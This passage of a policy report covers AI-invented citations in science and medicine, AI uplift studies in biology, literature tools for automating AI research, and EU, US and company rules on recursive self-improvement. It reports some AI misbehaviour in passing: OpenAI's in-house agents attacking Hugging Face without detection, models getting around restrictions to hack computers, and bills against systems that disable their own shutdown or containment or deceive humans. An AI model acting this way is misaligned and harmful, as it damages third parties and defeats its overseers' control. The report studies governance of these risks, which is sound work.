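*Cited but Not Verified (2026)* tested 14 models that write reports with citations. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims were factually accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* cites a test in which the source supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's research tool and 94% of the time for Claude with search. In another test, the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. These scores vary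 with the questions and the marking scheme, so none of them is a general error rate.

Invented references also reach the published literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They counted the references whose titles they couldn't find anywhere, then subtracted the number expected from ordinary mistakes, based on the rate before chatbots. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

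Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references, mixed in with real ones, so they are hard for a reader to notice. Existing checks also miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references got past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. In a sample of biology preprints that journals later published, 85% of the invented references were still in the published version.

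Researchers who study language models also cite papers that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found such citations in nearly 300 papers from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

### Undetected errors in medicine

In medicine, a doctor may act on a wrong summary before anyone notices the error. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. In early 2026, one biomedical paper in 277 cited at least one paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Review articles had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This is worrying because doctors often read reviews instead of the individual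 studies.

The share of references that are fabricated is uncertain. Topaz's figures imply about 0.013% at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for biomedical journals in August 2025, about twenty times as much. Topaz's group counted references that it could individually identify as fabricated, whereas Zhao's group attributed the whole rise in untraceable references to AI. Both groups found a steep increase.

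Topaz told ThePrint that journals had left 98.4% of the papers his team flagged unchanged. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that 18 of one paper's 30 references were fake, and that other papers were already citing some of the fakes. An AI literature tool that processes those papers could repeat the false evidence and cite a real paper for it.

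Translation can add its own errors, which a doctor who can't read the original can't easily spot. Andy Benzo, president-elect of the American Translators Association, told Leslie that people needn't check every AI translation but should check critical medical documents. A doctor could also use AI to find relevant trials, then read the actual results or ask a colleague to confirm the dose, patients and side effects. This takes longer than trusting the summary but much less time than searching without AI.

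Without AI tools, many doctors would not have a perfect human translation to read instead. Amano and colleagues point out that people already misunderstand English papers, and that the acceptable level of risk depends on the purpose. A slightly wrong translation may be good enough for deciding whether a paper is worth reading, but not for choosing a treatment.

### Help with dangerous biology

Tools that make papers easier to read do so for everyone, including people who want to misuse dual-use research. Published experiments have tested whether general chatbots, which can translate and simplify papers as well as answer questions, give such people a measurable advantage.

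Two early studies found no clear effect. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in January 2024 that teams with a language model and the internet produced no more viable attack plans than teams with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI reported a test with 100 biology experts and students, in which those who used GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those who didn't. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

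A later trial tested practical work rather than planning. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete the full set of laboratory tasks, although it did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Very few people in either group completed the full set, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

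These results suggest that people still needed practical skill even when they had clearer explanations. They are weaker evidence about today's models, which are much more capable than those in the trials. They also provide little evidence about experts, who already have the skill and might gain more from a tool that could compare hundreds of papers. None of the studies separated translation or summarising from the other help a chatbot gives, so they can't show how much of any risk comes from literature tools.

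### Finding ideas for better AI

A literature tool could also help automate AI research by suggesting what to try next. Useful methods sometimes move between fields, as residual connections did from computer vision to language models. A tool that compared thousands of papers might find other methods worth transferring, which a frontier developer's agents could then test.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested how well AI tools recognise whether anyone has already answered a question. He took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models and hid those papers from the tools. When he asked for a yes-or-no judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it made this clear for only 8%. It usually described related papers as having already done most of the research.

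Such answers could put researchers off good ideas, but Zyskind found a simple way to extract the information they left unclear. He built each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and separate checks of the papers it cited, which raised the share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. Across 22 models, the more capable ones also judged more accurately whether a question was open. A company could therefore probably get a better list of untried ideas than ordinary chatbot answers suggest.

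In a second experiment, on ranking ideas, Zyskind combined several models' ratings to predict how novel a proposal would seem to reviewers at a machine-learning conference. The method worked about as well as an earlier one that needed access to a model's internal workings, so anyone who can pay to use several commercial models could do it.

Neither experiment tested whether the ideas were good. An idea may be new because everyone who considered it saw that it wouldn't work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents attempting open-ended AI research failed partly because they were poor at this kind of judgment. Testing a longer list of ideas would also take more compute, which may already be scarce. Literature analysis alone is therefore a small part of the feedback loop. It matters more when a company connects it to agents that can run the tests, and a later section considers whether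 the law could distinguish between these two uses.

### Which papers a machine may read

Most of these tools work better when they can read full papers, and publishers are beginning to sell access to them. On 6 October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* reported that six publishers would share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that supplies AI firms with non-public data. The publishers include Sage, the BMJ Group and Wanfang Data, a Chinese research collection. Redpine will pay publishers and authors each time their papers are used.

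The deal could fill some of the gaps that Al Kalbani and colleagues found by letting AI agents read papers that would otherwise be blocked. But if Redpine passes the charges on, a tool that screens thousands of papers for one question could become expensive. Paid access also doesn't distinguish between summarising a trial for a doctor and looking for a new hypothesis, because an agent needs the same papers for both. Charging per use does require counting the uses, which could leave a record of how much agents read.

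Copyright law sometimes allows machine reading without such a deal. Text and data mining means using software to analyse large numbers of documents, and it usually involves copying them first. A 2019 European Union directive lets universities and other research organisations make those copies for scientific research if they have lawful access to the papers. Publishers can't remove this right by contract. Anyone else, including a company, may mine papers they have lawful access to, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right to mine them.

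The United Kingdom's copyright exception for text mining covers only non-commercial research. Japan's is broader and allows copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. The United States has no specific exception for text mining, so courts decide case by case whether a use counts as "fair use".

The European and British exceptions depend on lawful access, so they don't entitle anyone to bypass a paywall. A university researcher in France may have the right to mine a journal the university subscribes to, while an independent researcher without a subscription does not. Even a free article can be out of reach in practice if the website blocks automated requests.

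Publishing a translation can also infringe copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors have the exclusive right to authorise translations of their work, and many sign their rights over to a journal. A text-mining exception lets a researcher copy a paper to analyse it, but it doesn't generally allow anyone to post a full translation online. Open licences can give that permission. The six papers in Kleidermacher and Zou's quiz came from *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, two open-access journals. The most common open-access licence lets anyone translate a paper and share the result if they credit the authors and say that they have changed it. Some papers carry a "no derivatives" licence instead, which lets people share the original but not a translation.

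## What do current laws, companies and journals already require?

No law in the European Union or the United States limits how much AI research a company may hand over to AI, or how fast its models may improve. The EU can inspect and fine the makers of the most capable models, but lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover a model that a company uses only in-house. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. The only specific thresholds for AI research automation are in companies' own policies. Scientific publishers' rules mostly affect what researchers can submit.

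### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A robot scientist like Adam, built only to study yeast genes, would probably qualify.

A general chatbot does not qualify for the exemption, even when a scientist uses it for research. Under Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the Act, the Act still covers any other system that people use for research. If a chemist in Portugal translates a paper with a chatbot, the Act applies to the chatbot, but nearly all the duties fall on the company that makes it.

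Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its maker sells it or puts it into service. If a company uses model A to develop model B, Article 2(8) may exempt the work on B until B is in use, but it doesn't exempt A, which is already in use. A is exempt only if it falls under the separate exclusion for models built solely for scientific research.

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "scientific", so it is unclear whether research on better AI counts. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

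By analogy, an AI model would be scientific if researchers trained it to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting. A system that finds ways to get more computing power from a company's chips would be product-oriented and therefore covered.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, so size is a poor test. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a company might use a discovery from basic research as the design for its next model.

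### What makers of general-purpose models must do

The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These makers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, Article 55 also requires its maker to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

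Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which contains the closest thing the EU has to a rule about automating AI research. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A company that has signed the relevant chapter must describe how it has used a model to develop other models, and how it expects to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

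Signatories also agree to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company defines its own risk levels and criteria for accepting them. A company must update its assessment when a model's abilities change materially, for example because the model gains new tools, but the company judges which changes are material. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that a company could treat each small upgrade as immaterial even if the upgrades together made the model much more capable.

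The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has few people to follow them up, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

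The Office may also learn about problems late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with model makers.

### Does the Act cover a model that stays in-house?

The Act applies to an AI system once its maker puts it "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company does this when it gives its staff in the EU access to an AI research agent.

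The law is less clear about the underlying model, because the duties on general-purpose models begin only when a company places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A research agent is such a system, since a model can't do much research without tools and access to the company's code. On this reading, which Kwon and Casper share, most models that do real work inside a company would be covered.

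The main objection is that, under the same recital, the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers its research agents. Anthropic would find that difficult to argue, because its models now write over 90% of the code it needs to make its products.

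European Commission documents can be cited both for and against applying the EU AI Act to models used internally. According to the Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the Act does not cover research and development before a system or model reaches the market. But Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

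Whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally would have mattered in July, when such a model at OpenAI played the largest part in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the Act. Pistillo also prefers the broad reading but calls the question open.

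Even on the broad reading, the Act requires a link to the EU. An American company might create one by sending its agents' results to researchers in Paris, because the Act also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU. If the agents, the staff and the results all stayed in San Francisco, the Act might not apply until the company released something in Europe.

If a company only uses a model internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The detailed reports on what a model can do are tied to placing it on the market.

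### California and New York

Two American states explicitly regulate AI developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, have nearly identical provisions on such use. The provisions apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

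Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of its models. The framework must cover the possibility that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

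| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel | None in the Act |

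Kwon and Casper's main criticism is that neither law defines "extensively". A company might have ten engineers try an agent for a week, or it might have the agent lead a quarter of its research. The second is surely extensive, but neither law specifies the point between the two at which the duty begins.

Three months between summaries is also a long time in this field. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it over two or three of those periods. The states receive the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, and neither law provides for an independent check of whether those conclusions are accurate.

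SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal obligations, because a company has to follow the framework it publishes. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promised to stop using a model for research once the model reached a certain level of ability would have to keep that promise or openly withdraw it.

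### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the administration has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the same occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

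The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the agreement as "morally binding" and says it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) is more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that the companies in the accord had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, after the companies are supposed to have chosen the auditors who will examine those controls. The deadlines are a commitment to the president and are not legally binding.

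Outside auditors could still help if they see how a company uses AI in its own research. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that auditors can have access without being free to publish everything they find.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets out precautions for AI models with certain abilities. The table compares the 2025 versions, all of which treated the ability to do AI research as a danger in its own right.

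| | Ability that triggers action | Promised action | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. A higher level covers a dramatic acceleration of progress. | Stronger security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptably low | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust that appoints some of its members |
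| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Helping every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. A higher level covers fully automated AI research. | Stronger security at the first level. At the higher level, a halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards. | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | Making AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A separate level covers fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI. | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Google |

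The most common promise is better security, which makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model. This would help stop a capable research system from spreading, but it wouldn't slow down the company that owns it. The only promise in the table that would directly stop development is OpenAI's, and it applies only at the higher level.

That level is also very hard to reach. One way is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which would fall far short.

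The same doubling matters much more under Anthropic's current policy, which replaced the 2025 wording and includes a threshold for doubled progress. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. In February 2026, the company also dropped its commitment to pause training on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Company leaders will keep such a promise only as long as they think the company can withstand the consequences, and pausing alone hurts its position more as competitors get closer.

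Google said in its framework that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether they did.

The thresholds are also separate from the figures that companies now publish about automation. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high those figures would have to be before it limited anything. For example, Anthropic could report next year that Claude leads 60% of its research, and that figure would not trigger any action.

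Choosing such a number would be hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule against AI writing more than half of a company's code would have been easy to check, but companies passed that point without causing one.

Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that a company has suitable management processes, but they don't test whether its staff understand what its AI systems have produced.

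### Limits on papers

Science's own rules affect AI-driven research mainly at publication. On 1 October 2026, the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called the cap a stopgap.

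Submissions rose despite the cap, reaching 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September and a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. One month is too short to judge the policy, since the total might have risen further without it. But most researchers were always unlikely to reach the limit. Someone who goes from four papers a year to twelve with AI's help is still at half the permitted 24.

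The cap affects very prolific submitters much more. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to post the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. But the cap applies only after the research is done, and a company can get around it by publishing on its own website, as many already do, or by having more staff submit papers.

Journals mostly ask authors to disclose their use of AI. *PLOS Medicine* updated its policies on 2 December 2026. The editorial *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) discusses AI in research, writing and peer review, and aims to clarify what authors should disclose. PLOS journals already required authors to name any AI tool that contributed to a study or article, describe how they used it, and explain how they checked the results.

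Some publishers treat help with language more leniently. Springer Nature, for example, has let authors use AI to correct the grammar and improve the style of their own text without declaring it. Translation is harder to classify. If a chemist writes a paper in Portuguese and AI translates it into English, the ideas are the chemist's but AI has produced every published sentence. The safest course is to disclose the translation, which takes a line or two and doesn't prevent publication.

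Journals' disclosure rules work only if authors are honest, because editors can't reliably tell how someone produced a text. They also apply only to people who want to publish, so a frontier developer that finds a better training method and keeps it secret doesn't have to follow them.

### What no binding rule reaches

A large developer in California could let AI lead all of its research without breaking any state limit. It would have to assess the risks, submit summaries of those assessments and follow its own framework, which it could change during the research. In the EU, if the AI Act covers internal use, the company would also have to show that it judged the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

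Smaller companies have even more freedom. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. It could buy a lot of compute and run a highly automated laboratory without sending either state a summary. This may become more common if AI agents let a small staff do the work of a large one.

Governments also lack a systematic way to find out how automated AI research has become. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Alan Chan of GovAI and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which measurements to report. A company could meet every reporting deadline without telling a government what share of its research is led by AI or whether its progress is speeding up.

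Hardly any of these rules affect literature tools. None stops a scientist from translating, searching or summarising papers, although copyright law may limit copying and sharing. The EU's transparency rules are the most relevant. As 高 explains, they require makers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Tools that do not substantially change the meaning of the user's input are exempt, and a faithful translation might qualify.

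Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A medical journal could therefore publish AI translations without a label if its editors checked them first.

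## What would the proposed bans and pauses prohibit?

Two proposals from members of the US Congress go much further than any current law. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to ban self-improvement by AI models until a new federal agency approves it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to permanently ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work) and to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new government department has written rules for it. The text of the Sanders–Casar bill is public, but Khanna has shared only a summary of his proposal.

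The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, have also called for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long | Who could lift it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's ban | Models that improve themselves recursively, or that alter their own main goals, containment or off-switches | Until federal safeguards exist | A new federal agency | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |
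| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Permanently for superintelligence, and for other systems as long as they have the trait | Congress, by changing the law | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules | The department | The same as for the ban |
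| Türk's and the institute's calls | Use of RSI beyond some unspecified limit | Until research has made it safe | Not specified | Not specified |

### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Khanna summarized the Act for CNBC, which reported the summary on 28 September 2026. No text or bill number appears to have become public by early December.

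The part about controls would be fairly easy to apply, because an agent either has or hasn't switched off its own shutdown mechanism. How much the part about self-improvement would prohibit depends on how the term is defined. The AI Security Institute reserves the term RSI for a process that needs no human intervention. Under that definition, the ban wouldn't cover anything Anthropic says it does now, since a person still requests and approves every task that Claude leads. The company could legally automate much more of its research, as long as an employee approved each step, however quickly.

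Google DeepMind might already be in breach if the ban is read more loosely. Koray Kavukcuoglu has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, although people there still contribute to most code changes.

A model that does AI research mostly helps to build a different model, so a ban on models that improve themselves would miss this work unless the text also covered successors. For example, if Claude writes the training code for its successor, the Claude that wrote the code does not change.

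According to Stan, the criminal penalties apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, activity logs or containment systems, and to those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. RSI would happen inside a company, so if "deploy" excludes internal use, an engineer who started a self-improving system in the company's own data centre might commit no crime until someone released it. Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations.

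The ban is part of a larger plan to license AI. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency, which would also regulate the advanced chips the labs use. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna based the plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, and told CNBC that the bill should "give voice to the AI safety community".

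### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most fields or at most mental tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

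*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own short summary, describes something broader: a system that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The difference matters because current models already match or beat many professionals at mathematics, programming and some kinds of diagnosis. Someone could reasonably call that a broad range, but far fewer people would say that the models beat humans at most tasks.

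The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, says that the bill lists six, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development (R&D). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, and deployment explicitly includes internal use. This would close the gap that Khanna's summary may leave.

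Other traits on the list include an AI system's ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Programmers already use agents that rewrite some of the software around their models, which might count as modifying their own functions.

The separate pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before any public deployment.

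A fixed threshold gets easier to avoid as software improves. At the low end of the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and the pause would no longer cover it. Better software also drives the feedback loop that worries people most. The pause would stop the largest training runs, but the rule on precursor traits would have to deal with research that makes small runs more powerful.

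The staffing condition gives the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the appointees write weak rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave a few posts empty.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, people act recklessly when they know about a serious risk and ignore it. A manager who suspected that a new agent could greatly speed up AI research, but used it without testing it, might be guilty even without meaning to break the law.

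### What has happened to the bills

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass from the start, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

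Casar now seems interested in a narrower version. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But Reason found that the bill mentions RSI only once and doesn't define it. A bill that banned only RSI would need a definition, which neither proposal has yet provided.

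At the state level, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a California senator introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit recursive self-improvement without stopping it. The largest AI labs could use only a certain share of their compute for it, and the state's emergency services office would adjust that share every quarter.

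Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Halting new data centres would slow the software feedback loop only to the extent that research depends on extra computing power.

### Calls for a limit, and Anthropic's talk of a pause

In September 2026, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. Brakel (2026) repeated the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute two weeks later in *We must pressure AI companies*, responding to a joint statement in which several heads of state had asked for international control of frontier AI. He welcomed the statement but wanted more, including investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to shield AI companies from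 liability in exchange for accepting inspections.

Both calls are for a limit on RSI, not necessarily a complete ban, so a company could still use agents to fix code or monitor training runs. But neither Türk's request, as Brakel reports it, nor Brakel's own statement specifies what the limit would be. "Until it is safe" is also a harder condition to meet than Khanna's, because an agency can finish writing safeguards by a set date, while nobody knows how long the research would take or what result would be good enough.

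Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a pause. On 8 June 2026, Brakel's institute published a statement headlined "Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause". Four months earlier, the company had dropped its commitment to pause training on its own. Considering a pause did not bind Anthropic to anything, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's R&D.

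Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Such conditions help to explain how a company can favour a pause and carry on. If every company waits for the others, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to.

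An earlier appeal ran into this problem. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but neither happened. A law would at least solve the problem among American companies, because each would know that its domestic rivals had to stop too.

### The case for acting first

Supporters of a ban argue that governments have to make the rules before AI starts to improve itself quickly, because lawmaking may be too slow afterwards. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but only gained the power to enforce its duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. GovAI estimates that AI progress would become ten times faster only about 17 months after an intelligence explosion begins, or 29 months with a slower start.

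That calculation depends on full automation and high returns to research effort, neither of which is established. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, so a ban today might stop useful work before the danger arrived. But in Burtsev's model, a company could cross the threshold without anyone noticing, so a government that waited for clear evidence might act too late. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a runaway process could do and how quickly officials could impose a ban prepared in advance.

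Supporters also distrust the companies' promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they would stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to back this up. Casar told reporters that relying on commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

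The accusation is partly unfair. OpenAI promised to halt only if AI research became fully automated or about five times as fast, and there is no sign that this has happened. It also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Casar's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every company kept its word. OpenAI chose its own stopping point, and Anthropic removed its promise when it no longer wanted to be bound by it. Drug companies, by contrast, can't decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable in a new medicine.

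The Hugging Face attack is the sponsors' main example of companies losing control. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The attack did not involve RSI, but it casts doubt on whether a company would notice within hours if its research agents began doing something it hadn't approved.

Some people who build AI agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. The Associated Press received both men's statements with the bill. Their jobs give them a close view of the technology, but the sponsors chose whose statements to share, so the statements don't show what most employees think.

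### Would the bans cover today's models?

Reason's main criticism is that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. If the sponsors are right, possessing one of these models would be illegal as soon as the bill took effect.

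A court might read the law more narrowly and decide that a system can "automate" AI research only if it can do all of it. No public evidence shows that any model can, and in Epoch AI's test, models fell far short of a human training method. American courts also tend to interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. But a system could still be covered if it can "greatly accelerate" the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and it would be odd to call that a small acceleration. Few companies would want to test this in court, because the penalty is 20 years in prison.

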